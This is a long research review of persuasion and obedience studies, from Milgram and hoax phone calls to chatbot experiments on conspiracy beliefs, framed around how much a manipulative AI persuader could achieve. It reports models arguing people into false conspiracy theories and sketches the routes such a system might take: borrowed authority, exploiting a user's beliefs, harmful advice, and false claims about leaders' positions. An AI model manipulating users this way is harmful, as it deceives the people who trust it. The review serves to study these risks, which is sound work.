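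## Whether people obey authority or follow causes they accept

An instruction can also get people to act without changing their opinions. If people do whatever someone in authority tells them, a strong persuader might hardly need arguments. The usual evidence for such obedience is Stanley Milgram's shock experiments, which he ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University.

Milgram advertised for volunteers for a study of memory. Each volunteer met another man who seemed to be a volunteer but was working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The learner sat in the next room and tried to remember pairs of words. Each time he made a mistake, an experimenter told the teacher to punish him with an electric shock, using a machine with 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter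 used up to four set phrases, known as prods. He started with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was essential, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on".

In the first version of the experiment, 26 of 40 men went all the way to 450 volts. The learner did not cry out in that version, but when Milgram added cries, 25 of 40 still did. That was about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted after reading the plan.

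Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and small changes in the situation greatly affected how many people obeyed. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results against his handwritten records.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| The learner is in the next room and does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
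| The learner is in the next room and cries out | 25 of 40 |
| The learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The teacher chooses the level of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

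Across the 21 versions that can be compared, 43.6% of participants went to 450 volts, so most people refused at some point. The last row shows that very few wanted to hurt the learner. Participants were also influenced more by peers who refused than by peers who urged them on. When two other teachers refused, only a tenth of participants carried on, but when two others urged them to continue, the number who reached the end rose only from 25 to 29.

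The effect of the experimenter's absence is most relevant to a persuader that works at a distance. Milgram reported that some participants told the experimenter over the telephone that they were raising the voltage when they were giving the weakest shock.

### What later researchers could repeat

Nobody can repeat the full procedure today, because it was so distressing for the participants. Elms (2009) noted that research ethics boards had discouraged or prevented replications. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) compromised by stopping at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of those who went past this point continued to the end.

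In Burger's basic version, 70% of participants were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. If 79% of them had continued to the end, about 55% of all participants would have reached 450 volts. Burger had excluded people the experiment might upset too much, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved.

Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first, and 63% of them were still ready to go on. This seems to contradict Milgram's result with two refusing teachers, but Burger's participants saw only one person refuse, and his experiment ended before the learner's protests became desperate.

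*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) used a similar procedure in Poland, with ten switches. Of the 80 participants, 90% pressed all ten, according to *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017). *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) later found the same rate in the standard version of its experiment, where 36 of 40 people pressed every switch.

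The 2025 experiment left out the learner's demand for release to spare the participants stress. Dominic Packer (2008) had found that Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner makes this demand. The Polish participants heard cries of pain, but nobody asked them to stop, so the 90% is weak evidence of how many would have gone on to 450 volts. These replications show that most people will still start hurting a stranger when a scientist asks them to, but not how many would continue to the end.

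### Surrender, commitment or disbelief

Milgram thought that people in his laboratory entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter's will and felt that he was responsible for what they did. This would explain why so many carried on when someone else pressed the switch. But when Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's account, reply that people may blame themselves afterwards for things that did not feel like their own doing at the time.

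Participants also did not behave much like instruments of the experimenter. According to FORRT's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*, many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers as they read them out.

A rival theory, engaged followership, holds that people carry out harmful orders because they identify with the authority's cause. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Alexander Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that Milgram's participants were torn between the learner and the experimenter, and kept going if they believed enough in the science. They quote a participant who was "happy to have been of service" and wanted the experiments to continue as long as good could come of them. (Nick Haslam, who led the *Meta-Milgram* analysis, is a different researcher.)

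Their best evidence is that the prods worked less well the more they sounded like orders. People often went on after hearing that the experiment required it, but typically refused after the fourth prod, which told them they had no choice. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) restaged the experiment with actors immersed in their characters, and again almost everyone refused after the fourth prod. If people were simply inclined to obey, a clear order should have worked best.

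The fourth prod might have failed however the experimenter had worded it, because he used it only on people who had already resisted the other three. To avoid this problem, researchers ran an online task in which different participants received different prods. The participants had to apply unkind adjectives to increasingly pleasant groups of people. They continued for longer when the prod appealed to science than when it resembled an order. Choosing an adjective is very different from giving someone electric shocks, but the result suggests that the sequence of the prods isn't the whole explanation.

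In another experiment, reported in Pacific Standard's *The Complex Reasons We Comply With Authority*, researchers asked people to reduce a partner's income in a game. People complied most when told that doing so "would be especially useful", and making the request a direct order did little to increase compliance.

Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may hear an order in a professor's polite request, just as an employee does when the boss asks whether she could stay late. They add that the fourth prod contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked, which could make anyone rebel. Gibson (2018), in *Obedience without orders*, similarly questions whether obedience has to be a response to direct orders. If it does not, the failure of the fourth prod counts against the popular image of people instantly obeying commands, but not against the broader idea that they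 defer to those in charge.

Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (*Engaged followership and toxic science*, 2022) told some participants that an unpleasant online task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, which people tend to see as less scientific. The neuroscience group completed more of the task in two studies, but the effect did not appear in a third. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the study as a commercial marketing test. Science may therefore have mattered less to Milgram's participants than the theory suggests, though they could still have felt bound to do what they had agreed to.

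Recordings of Milgram's original sessions raise another difficulty for the idea that participants gave shocks because they cared about the science. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes an analysis of 136 of the recordings, which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy published that year. Participants, in the role of teacher, were supposed to follow five steps for every shock, including reading out a question and judging the answer. According to Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure. Some pressed the switch without first announcing the voltage. Someone who cared about the science would presumably have tried to run the memory test properly. These participants sound more like people trying to get an unpleasant task over with.

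Milgram's participants may also have suspected that the experiment was staged. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, by the psychologist Gina Perry and colleagues, analyses an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) also describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they had not thought the learner was really being harmed.

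People who have just appeared to torture a stranger have good reason to say they never believed it, so these statements may exaggerate their doubts. Disbelief also could not explain all of the obedience. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, about 56% of participants said they had fully believed the shocks were painful, and another 24% said they had thought the shocks were probably real. Perry's evidence still suggests that Milgram's 65% obedience rate overstates how many people would knowingly do serious harm.

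Embarrassment is another possible explanation. Milgram noticed that people were afraid of seeming rude if they refused to continue in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that grouped versions of his experiment by whether stopping meant confronting the experimenter directly. On average, about 55% of participants went to the end in versions that required a confrontation, compared with about 11% in the others. The versions also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the behavior of participants who cheated rather than refuse openly when the experimenter gave orders by telephone.

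### A persuader with no standing

A chatbot with no official role and no cause in common with its users should fail if it tells one of them to hurt somebody. This follows from any of these accounts, but they differ on what the chatbot would need to succeed.

If Milgram was right, a manipulative chatbot needs a position that lets the user feel that someone else is responsible. An AI system might have such a position if a hospital or an employer put it in charge of staff. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a title is less important than a cause the user already believes in, which a chatbot could discover by asking about the user's politics or religion. If much of the obedience in Milgram's experiments came from people doubting that the shocks were real, the chatbot mainly needs to convince the user that nobody will get hurt. And if people obey to avoid an awkward scene, a chatbot would have difficulty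 getting people to obey, because a user can close the window without offending anyone.

Milgram's experiments suggest that it can be easy for a person to gain authority from someone who already has it. In one version, the experimenter put an apparent volunteer in charge before leaving the room. The man was no expert and had only the authority the experimenter had just given him, but 11 of 20 participants obeyed him up to the maximum shock. When an apparent volunteer with no authority suggested raising the shocks, 4 of 20 went that far. Nick Haslam and colleagues think the lower figure was due more to the lack of a firm instruction than to the man's lack of status.

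### Nurses and telephone callers

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment in real hospital wards. A man telephoned a nurse, said he was a doctor she had never met, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum dose on the label. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to accept such orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the approved list, but 21 of 22 nurses were about to give it when an observer stopped them. The drug was fictional, and the bottle contained something harmless. Hofling also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would have refused.

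Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) suspected that Hofling had made it unusually hard for the nurses to use their own judgement. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten could not know what an overdose would do. In Rank and Jacobson's version, the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital staff and ordered too much Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose.

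The caller in the second experiment had, if anything, more authority than the stranger in the first, so authority alone cannot explain Hofling's result. Most nurses refused when they knew enough to see the danger and could ask someone else. But the experiments were small and differed in several ways, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the two studies. Nurses also did not stop deferring altogether, since almost half of those surveyed by Sharon Krackow and Thomas Blass (1995) remembered carrying out a doctor's order that they thought might harm the patient.

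In a series of crimes in the United States, people obeyed orders that no ethics committee would allow in an experiment. Over roughly a decade up to 2004, a caller posing as a police officer telephoned managers at about 70 restaurants and shops, mostly fast-food outlets. He accused a young employee of theft and told the manager to detain and strip-search her. At a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, the call lasted more than three hours. An assistant manager obeyed, and a man she had brought in to watch the employee sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's orders. The call ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part. The assistant manager then rang her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on the other line, and discovered the hoax. In 2006 a jury acquitted the man accused of making the call.

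The caller's only authority was what he claimed over the telephone. He gave the manager a cause she could accept, helping the police catch a thief, and increased his demands gradually, as Milgram had with the shocks. He also kept her on the line, which made it hard for her to check his story. Fraudsters who pose as bank staff use much the same methods.

These cases prove that words alone can make some people do terrible things to someone in front of them. They don't show how many people would, because a manager who hung up at once had little reason to report the call. If one manager in a hundred complied, the caller would have needed 7,000 calls to find 70, and nobody knows how many he made. An AI could hold thousands of long conversations, which a human caller could hardly manage.

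### Small favours

Salespeople and fundraisers rely on milder methods, such as the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request to make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, only 17% of Californian householders agreed to have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. Among those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% said yes.

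The usual effect is far smaller. Pooled analyses put the average correlation between using the technique and getting agreement at about 0.15 to 0.17. If half of all participants in an experiment agreed, that would mean roughly 58% of those who received the small request first agreed, compared with 42% of the others. In one of these analyses, nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

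The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then follows it with a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to counsel offenders every week for two years, and after these students refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment, and agreement rose from 34% to 51%, about half the original increase.

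Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) pooled experiments on door-in-the-face and found that it made people more likely to agree to a request, but its effect on whether they then carried it out was not statistically significant. In the low-ball technique, the persuader gets someone to agree to a deal and then reveals worse terms, like a car dealer who adds a fee after the customer has decided to buy. Jerry Burger and David Caputo (2015) found that the technique was, on average, about as effective as foot-in-the-door.

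An increase from 42% to 58% makes a request 38% more likely to succeed, which exceeds the 30% that Kokotajlo thought would be "a big deal" if software could achieve it. But he was imagining an improvement across all kinds of requests, and these experiments mostly concern small favours that many people would have done anyway. The techniques are also public knowledge, and no salesman has gained control over his customers by using them. An AI might learn which technique suits which person, but we can't tell from these experiments how much that would add.

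### Robots and AI advice

Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues (2023) replaced the professor in their ten-switch version of Milgram's experiment with a humanoid robot. Of the 20 people who took instructions from the robot, 90% pressed every switch, as did 90% of the 20 who took them from a human. People might be expected to refuse a robot that told them to hurt someone, since it has no feelings to offend and no professional standing to lose.

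With such small groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. A university had also put the robot in charge, so participants may have been deferring to the people behind it. In an earlier study by Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013), an experimenter kept telling people to rename computer files, a harmless but extremely dull task. Of those with a human experimenter, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with only 46% of those with a small robot. More people defied the robot in this study than in the later one, even though they had no victim to worry about. So people do not always give a machine the same authority as a person.

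Fear can also lead people to follow a machine. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. Half of them had seen the robot make mistakes minutes earlier, on the way to the meeting room. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they knew.

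Robinette's participants wanted to get out, and they assumed someone had built the robot to help them. Nobody was ordering them to act against their own aims. Their mistake was to trust the robot after it had given them reason not to, which resembles the way many people now use chatbots.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and let them consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when it gave correct answers and 15 points less accurate when it gave wrong ones. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

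This is awkward for Mercier, who uses such puzzles to show how well people recognise a good argument. Anyone can check these answers, but many participants evidently did not. In a further experiment, the researchers paid for correct answers and told people straight away whether they were right. Participants then rejected more of the chatbot's mistakes, which fits Mercier's view that people check more carefully when mistakes have consequences for them, but they still accepted many.

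Experts can also be misled by bad advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. They did not accept every error, and written cases lack the consequences of treating a real patient.

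Members of the public are even less likely to spot bad medical advice. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by AI. The participants could hardly tell the two apart, and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They had no obvious way of telling that the inaccurate answers were wrong, and said they would be willing to follow them, although these were only stated intentions.

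*When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint that develops a questionnaire on the subject, defines obedience to AI as a tendency to see AI systems as legitimate authorities and defer to their directives. People can take a chatbot's medical advice without seeing it as an authority in this sense. They may just think it knows more than they do, and would ignore it if it told them to hurt a neighbour. A malicious system would therefore probably be more effective if it gave harmful advice to someone who had asked for help than if it gave orders. This is because a nurse can refuse an order she thinks is dangerous, but someone who trusts bad advice does not know there is anything to refuse.

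## Whether party loyalty shuts out evidence

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually just wants the right answer, but someone who asks whether her party's tax policy works may be hoping for a particular one. The argument that a strong persuader could exploit people assumes that they defend beliefs tied to their group. If they do this by ignoring evidence against those beliefs, their loyalty should at least protect them from manipulation by outsiders.

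### The evidence for motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda described how people can reach the conclusions they want while believing they are being objective. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her best exam results and forget her failures, without noticing that her memory could have supported the opposite conclusion just as well. But Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so the student still needs a case that would convince someone with no stake in the answer.

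In one of Kunda's experiments (1987), people read an article claiming that caffeine increased women's risk of a breast disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who were not at risk, coffee drinking made no such difference.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, looked for the same bias in politics. They gave 262 American students two tasks, one about gun control and the other about affirmative action. In one task, the students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. In the other, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Although the researchers had told them to be even-handed, students tended to choose arguments from groups they agreed with and rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The bias was clearest among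 students who felt strongly and knew most about politics, and these students' attitudes also became more extreme.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues (2017) tested whether being good with numbers reduces such bias. They divided 1,111 Americans into groups at random and showed some of them the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. In one version the figures were:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
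|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. The cream can seem to work at first glance because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. They did much better on the handgun ban problem when the correct answer suited their politics. Among the most numerate, people whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right than people whose side the data contradicted. Among the least numerate, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer that seems right at first glance.

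Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) gave students a mock news story in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions added that an official investigation had found no such weapons. About a third of conservatives who read the story without this correction believed Iraq had had the weapons, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who read it with the correction. This became known as the backfire effect. If it were common, an outsider who argued with loyal partisans would only strengthen their beliefs.

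### What happened when researchers looked again

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tried to produce the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected misleading statements by American politicians on 52 issues and never found it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals' beliefs on 85% of the issues, conservatives' on 83% and moderates' on 96%, so ideology made some difference, but not a large one.

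Wood and Porter found backfire on one of the 36 issues in an earlier draft, the Iraqi weapons. Poynter (2016) reported that the effect disappeared when they worded the correction more simply. Nyhan himself later accepted that backfire is rare. In a 2021 article, he argued that false beliefs persist because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the claims.

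Later studies have also failed to support Kahan's finding that numerate people are more biased. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated his experiment and could not reproduce the effect. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans. These studies are evidence against the idea that clever people are especially biased, but people of every level of ability could still favour answers that suit their side.

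The claim that a balanced set of arguments drives people further apart was doubtful from the start. Its most famous support was a 1979 study by Charles Lord and colleagues of attitudes to the death penalty. Taber and Lodge pointed out that this study asked people whether they thought their views had become more extreme. Later researchers who measured attitudes before and after had repeatedly failed to find the effect. Taber and Lodge believed they found it because they used more heated arguments and better measures. In their search task, students may have grown more extreme because the one-sided arguments they chose persuaded them. That cannot explain why students also grew more extreme after reading a balanced set, but there was no comparison group that read nothing.

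The political scientist Alexander Coppock (2023) collected many survey experiments in *Persuasion in Parallel*. When people on opposite sides received the same information, they generally moved in the same direction by similar amounts. Suppose one person's support for the death penalty is 80 on a 100-point scale and another's is 20. Both read a study suggesting that the death penalty does not deter murder, and each person's support falls by three points. The study has persuaded them equally, but an observer could miss this because they still disagree by 60 points.

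People can also shift their views towards an argument they call weak. Taber and Lodge's students may have sincerely rated the other side's arguments as poor but still given them some weight, so a persuader who went only by their complaints would underestimate the arguments' effect.

### How unbiased people can look biased

Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued that most experiments on political bias cannot separate what people want to be true from what they already think is true. A message that suits someone's party usually also fits her earlier beliefs, so either could be the reason she finds it convincing. Kunda noted that psychologists in the 1970s had raised the same objection to research on self-serving beliefs.

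An invented example shows how people with no preferences can produce the usual results. Priya puts the chance that banning concealed handguns reduces crime at 80%, and Tom puts it at 20%. Both read a study reporting that a ban reduced crime. They agree that a sound study is right 90% of the time, that a botched one is right 50% of the time, and that this study is equally likely to be either.

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It can be written as:

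odds after = odds before × (chance of this report if the ban works ÷ chance of this report if it does not)

The chance of this report is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the ban works and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it does not. Priya and Tom should each multiply their odds that the ban works by 7/3, which raises hers from 4:1 to 28:3 and his from 1:4 to 7:12.

They should also revise their opinion of the study. Given her beliefs, Priya thinks a sound study has a 74% chance of reporting that the ban worked (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Tom puts that chance at 26%. Both think a botched study has a 50% chance of reporting it. Since the study did report that the ban worked, Priya should trust it more and Tom should trust it less.

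| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ban works, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the ban works, after reading | 90% | 37% |
| Chance that the study is sound, before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading | 60% | 34% |

In this example, Tom has no preference about what the study finds, and he has moved towards its conclusion despite thinking the study was probably botched. A researcher who asked him only about the study's quality might still accuse him of dismissing evidence he disliked.

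This objection may apply even to Kahan's experiment, which asked what the table showed and not whether handgun bans work. People check a surprising result more carefully. A shopper who gets a £400 bill for one bag of groceries will add it up again, but she might not notice a £2 error.

The objection does not prove that people reason without bias, since Tom's low opinion of handgun bans might itself come from years of wishful thinking or one-sided news. But it matters to a persuader whether Tom merely starts from different beliefs or is defending a conclusion he wants. Enough good evidence should change his mind in the first case, but in the second the persuader may have to change what Tom wants.

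### Following the leader

Partisans can listen to the other side and still give their own leaders too much weight. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students a proposed welfare programme that was either very generous or very strict. When students weren't told which party supported the programme, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When they were told, they tended to side with their own party whatever the programme offered, but thought they had judged it on its details.

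*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reviews experiments on how parties' positions influence people's views. In one by Seth Hill and Gregory Huber (2019), people moved their own positions closer to their party's after learning how each party's members of Congress had voted on a bill. The review also cites evidence that parties' positions sometimes have little effect. John Bullock (2011), for example, found that when people received a substantial description of a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did. Loyalists seem to rely on their party's position most when they know little else about a policy.

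Experiments like these can't show whether people choose a leader for his policies or adopt the policies after choosing him. In *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz (2012) used repeated interviews with the same voters. During the 2000 American presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. As the proposal became prominent, voters were more likely to adopt the position of the candidate they already supported than to switch to the candidate who agreed with them, and few seem to have switched.

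Lenz found the same pattern on many other issues, though voters did judge leaders on performance, especially on the economy. His evidence makes it more likely that voters who tolerate an unpleasant leader for his policies will adopt that leader's new policies if he changes them.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) tested this with Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times. They could therefore truthfully tell some Republicans that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were most likely to follow him. So were people who called themselves conservative, even when the policy was liberal.

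Following a leader this way can be reasonable. A Republican who knows little about health insurance may trust Trump's position over her own guess, as a patient trusts her doctor. That explanation fits people with little political knowledge better than it fits self-described conservatives who follow him to the left on familiar issues such as the minimum wage.

### Arguments against the leader's position

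Loyalty could still protect people from persuasion by outsiders if they stopped listening to arguments their leader opposed. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 48 persuasive messages about 24 policy issues. They randomly varied whether American partisans read an argument, and whether they learnt that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view.

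The leader's position influenced people's attitudes, often more than the argument did. But the argument worked about as well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. For example, if an argument raised support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowered it by 6, support would fall by 2 points among people who encountered both, instead of the 6 it would have fallen without the argument. According to *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an article by Rand for MIT IDE, partisans treated arguments and their leader's cues as "two separate pieces of evidence".

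Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reanalysed the data and confirmed the result in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*. But participants learnt only their leader's position. In ordinary politics, the leader's allies would also supply reasons to reject the argument, and those reasons might weaken its effect more than the leader's position alone did.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

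Many psychologists thought conspiracy theories would be especially hard to correct, because believing them met a need, such as the need to feel in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that previous corrections had been too general. A man who thinks the 2020 American election was stolen because of a particular video from a counting centre will not be persuaded by a leaflet that never mentions that video.

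Costello and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then read their answers and tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. This was a reduction of about a fifth, and it had not faded two months later.

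The conversations also reduced belief in theories close to party loyalty. Belief in fraud at the 2020 election fell by about 11 points. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said their theory was extremely important to their worldview. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, but 27% of those who had discussed it in the first experiment no longer thought it more likely true than false.

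*Science* later published an expression of concern about the study. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explained that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the published dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and still estimated the reduction at about 20%. The 16.8 and 12.3 point figures come from the original analysis and may have changed. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the basic finding in two experiments.

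The conversation seems to persuade people mainly through facts. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of it with 1,297 people, and most remained effective. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis in which checking specific dates and numbers worked better than general appeals to be sceptical.

A chatbot has fewer facts to use straight after a shocking event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. It still reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the events by about 7 points compared with a control group, and it did better than a list of known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost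 nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for more information.

Republicans believed these theories more strongly than Democrats, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the conversations changed people's beliefs. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the chatbot were less likely to suspect a hidden truth behind the second, two months later. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church soon afterwards.

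### Talking people into them

These results are less reassuring because facts can also be used to persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

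| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory as readily as the version without safeguards. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favour, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

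Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by roughly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote a theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

The truth still had some advantages. GPT-4o without safeguards moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after talking with the newer models. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it affected their posts much less. People may be more careful when a mistake could damage their reputation, which fits Hugo Mercier's view that they check more when errors have consequences.

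The researchers corrected the false claims as soon as each experiment ended, and belief then fell below its starting level. New false beliefs are therefore easy to reverse immediately, but the experiments did not measure how long they would last without a correction, which a malicious persuader would not offer.

Neither political identification nor conservatism reliably predicted how far the chatbots shifted people's beliefs. Those who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions. Frequent AI users and more educated people were more resistant, which is evidence against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. But all the participants started out unsure, so the experiments do not show that a chatbot could talk a committed sceptic into a conspiracy theory, or persuade a loyal Democrat to accept one that made Republicans look good.

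Rand, who took part in much of this research, argues that chatbots' success in moving voters towards candidates they opposed is further evidence against the usual account of motivated reasoning. He told AFP that such findings "go against the dominant narrative in political psychology", Free Malaysia Today reported.

### What loyalty offers a persuader

Party loyalty protects people from persuasion by outsiders less than psychologists once thought, but partisans may still avoid the other side's arguments, as the students in Taber and Lodge's study tended to. A chatbot that partisans already consult can reach them despite this avoidance, because it need not have a party label.

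A persuader that speaks for someone's own side has a further advantage. Barber and Pope's participants only read a statement of Trump's position in a survey, rather than hearing him give a speech. So a persuader may not need to be the leader, or even imitate him, if people believe what it tells them about his views. A false claim about Trump's position on abortion would soon be denied, but one about his position on an obscure banking rule, made in a private conversation, might not be. A party leader using a persuasive AI would not have to lie about his position.

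Even a trusted leader cannot persuade his followers of everything. In August 2021 Trump told a rally in Alabama that he recommended the Covid-19 vaccines, and some of the crowd booed him. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) found that unvaccinated Republicans became somewhat more willing to get vaccinated after seeing prominent Republicans, including Trump, endorse vaccination. Many of his supporters still refused, although the vaccines had been developed under his administration.

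## How far a conversation with an AI moves people

A chatbot arguing with a stranger has no loyal followers, so it has to persuade by what it says. Early studies mostly compared chatbots with ordinary people recruited online, who may not be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders the best possible chance. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations.

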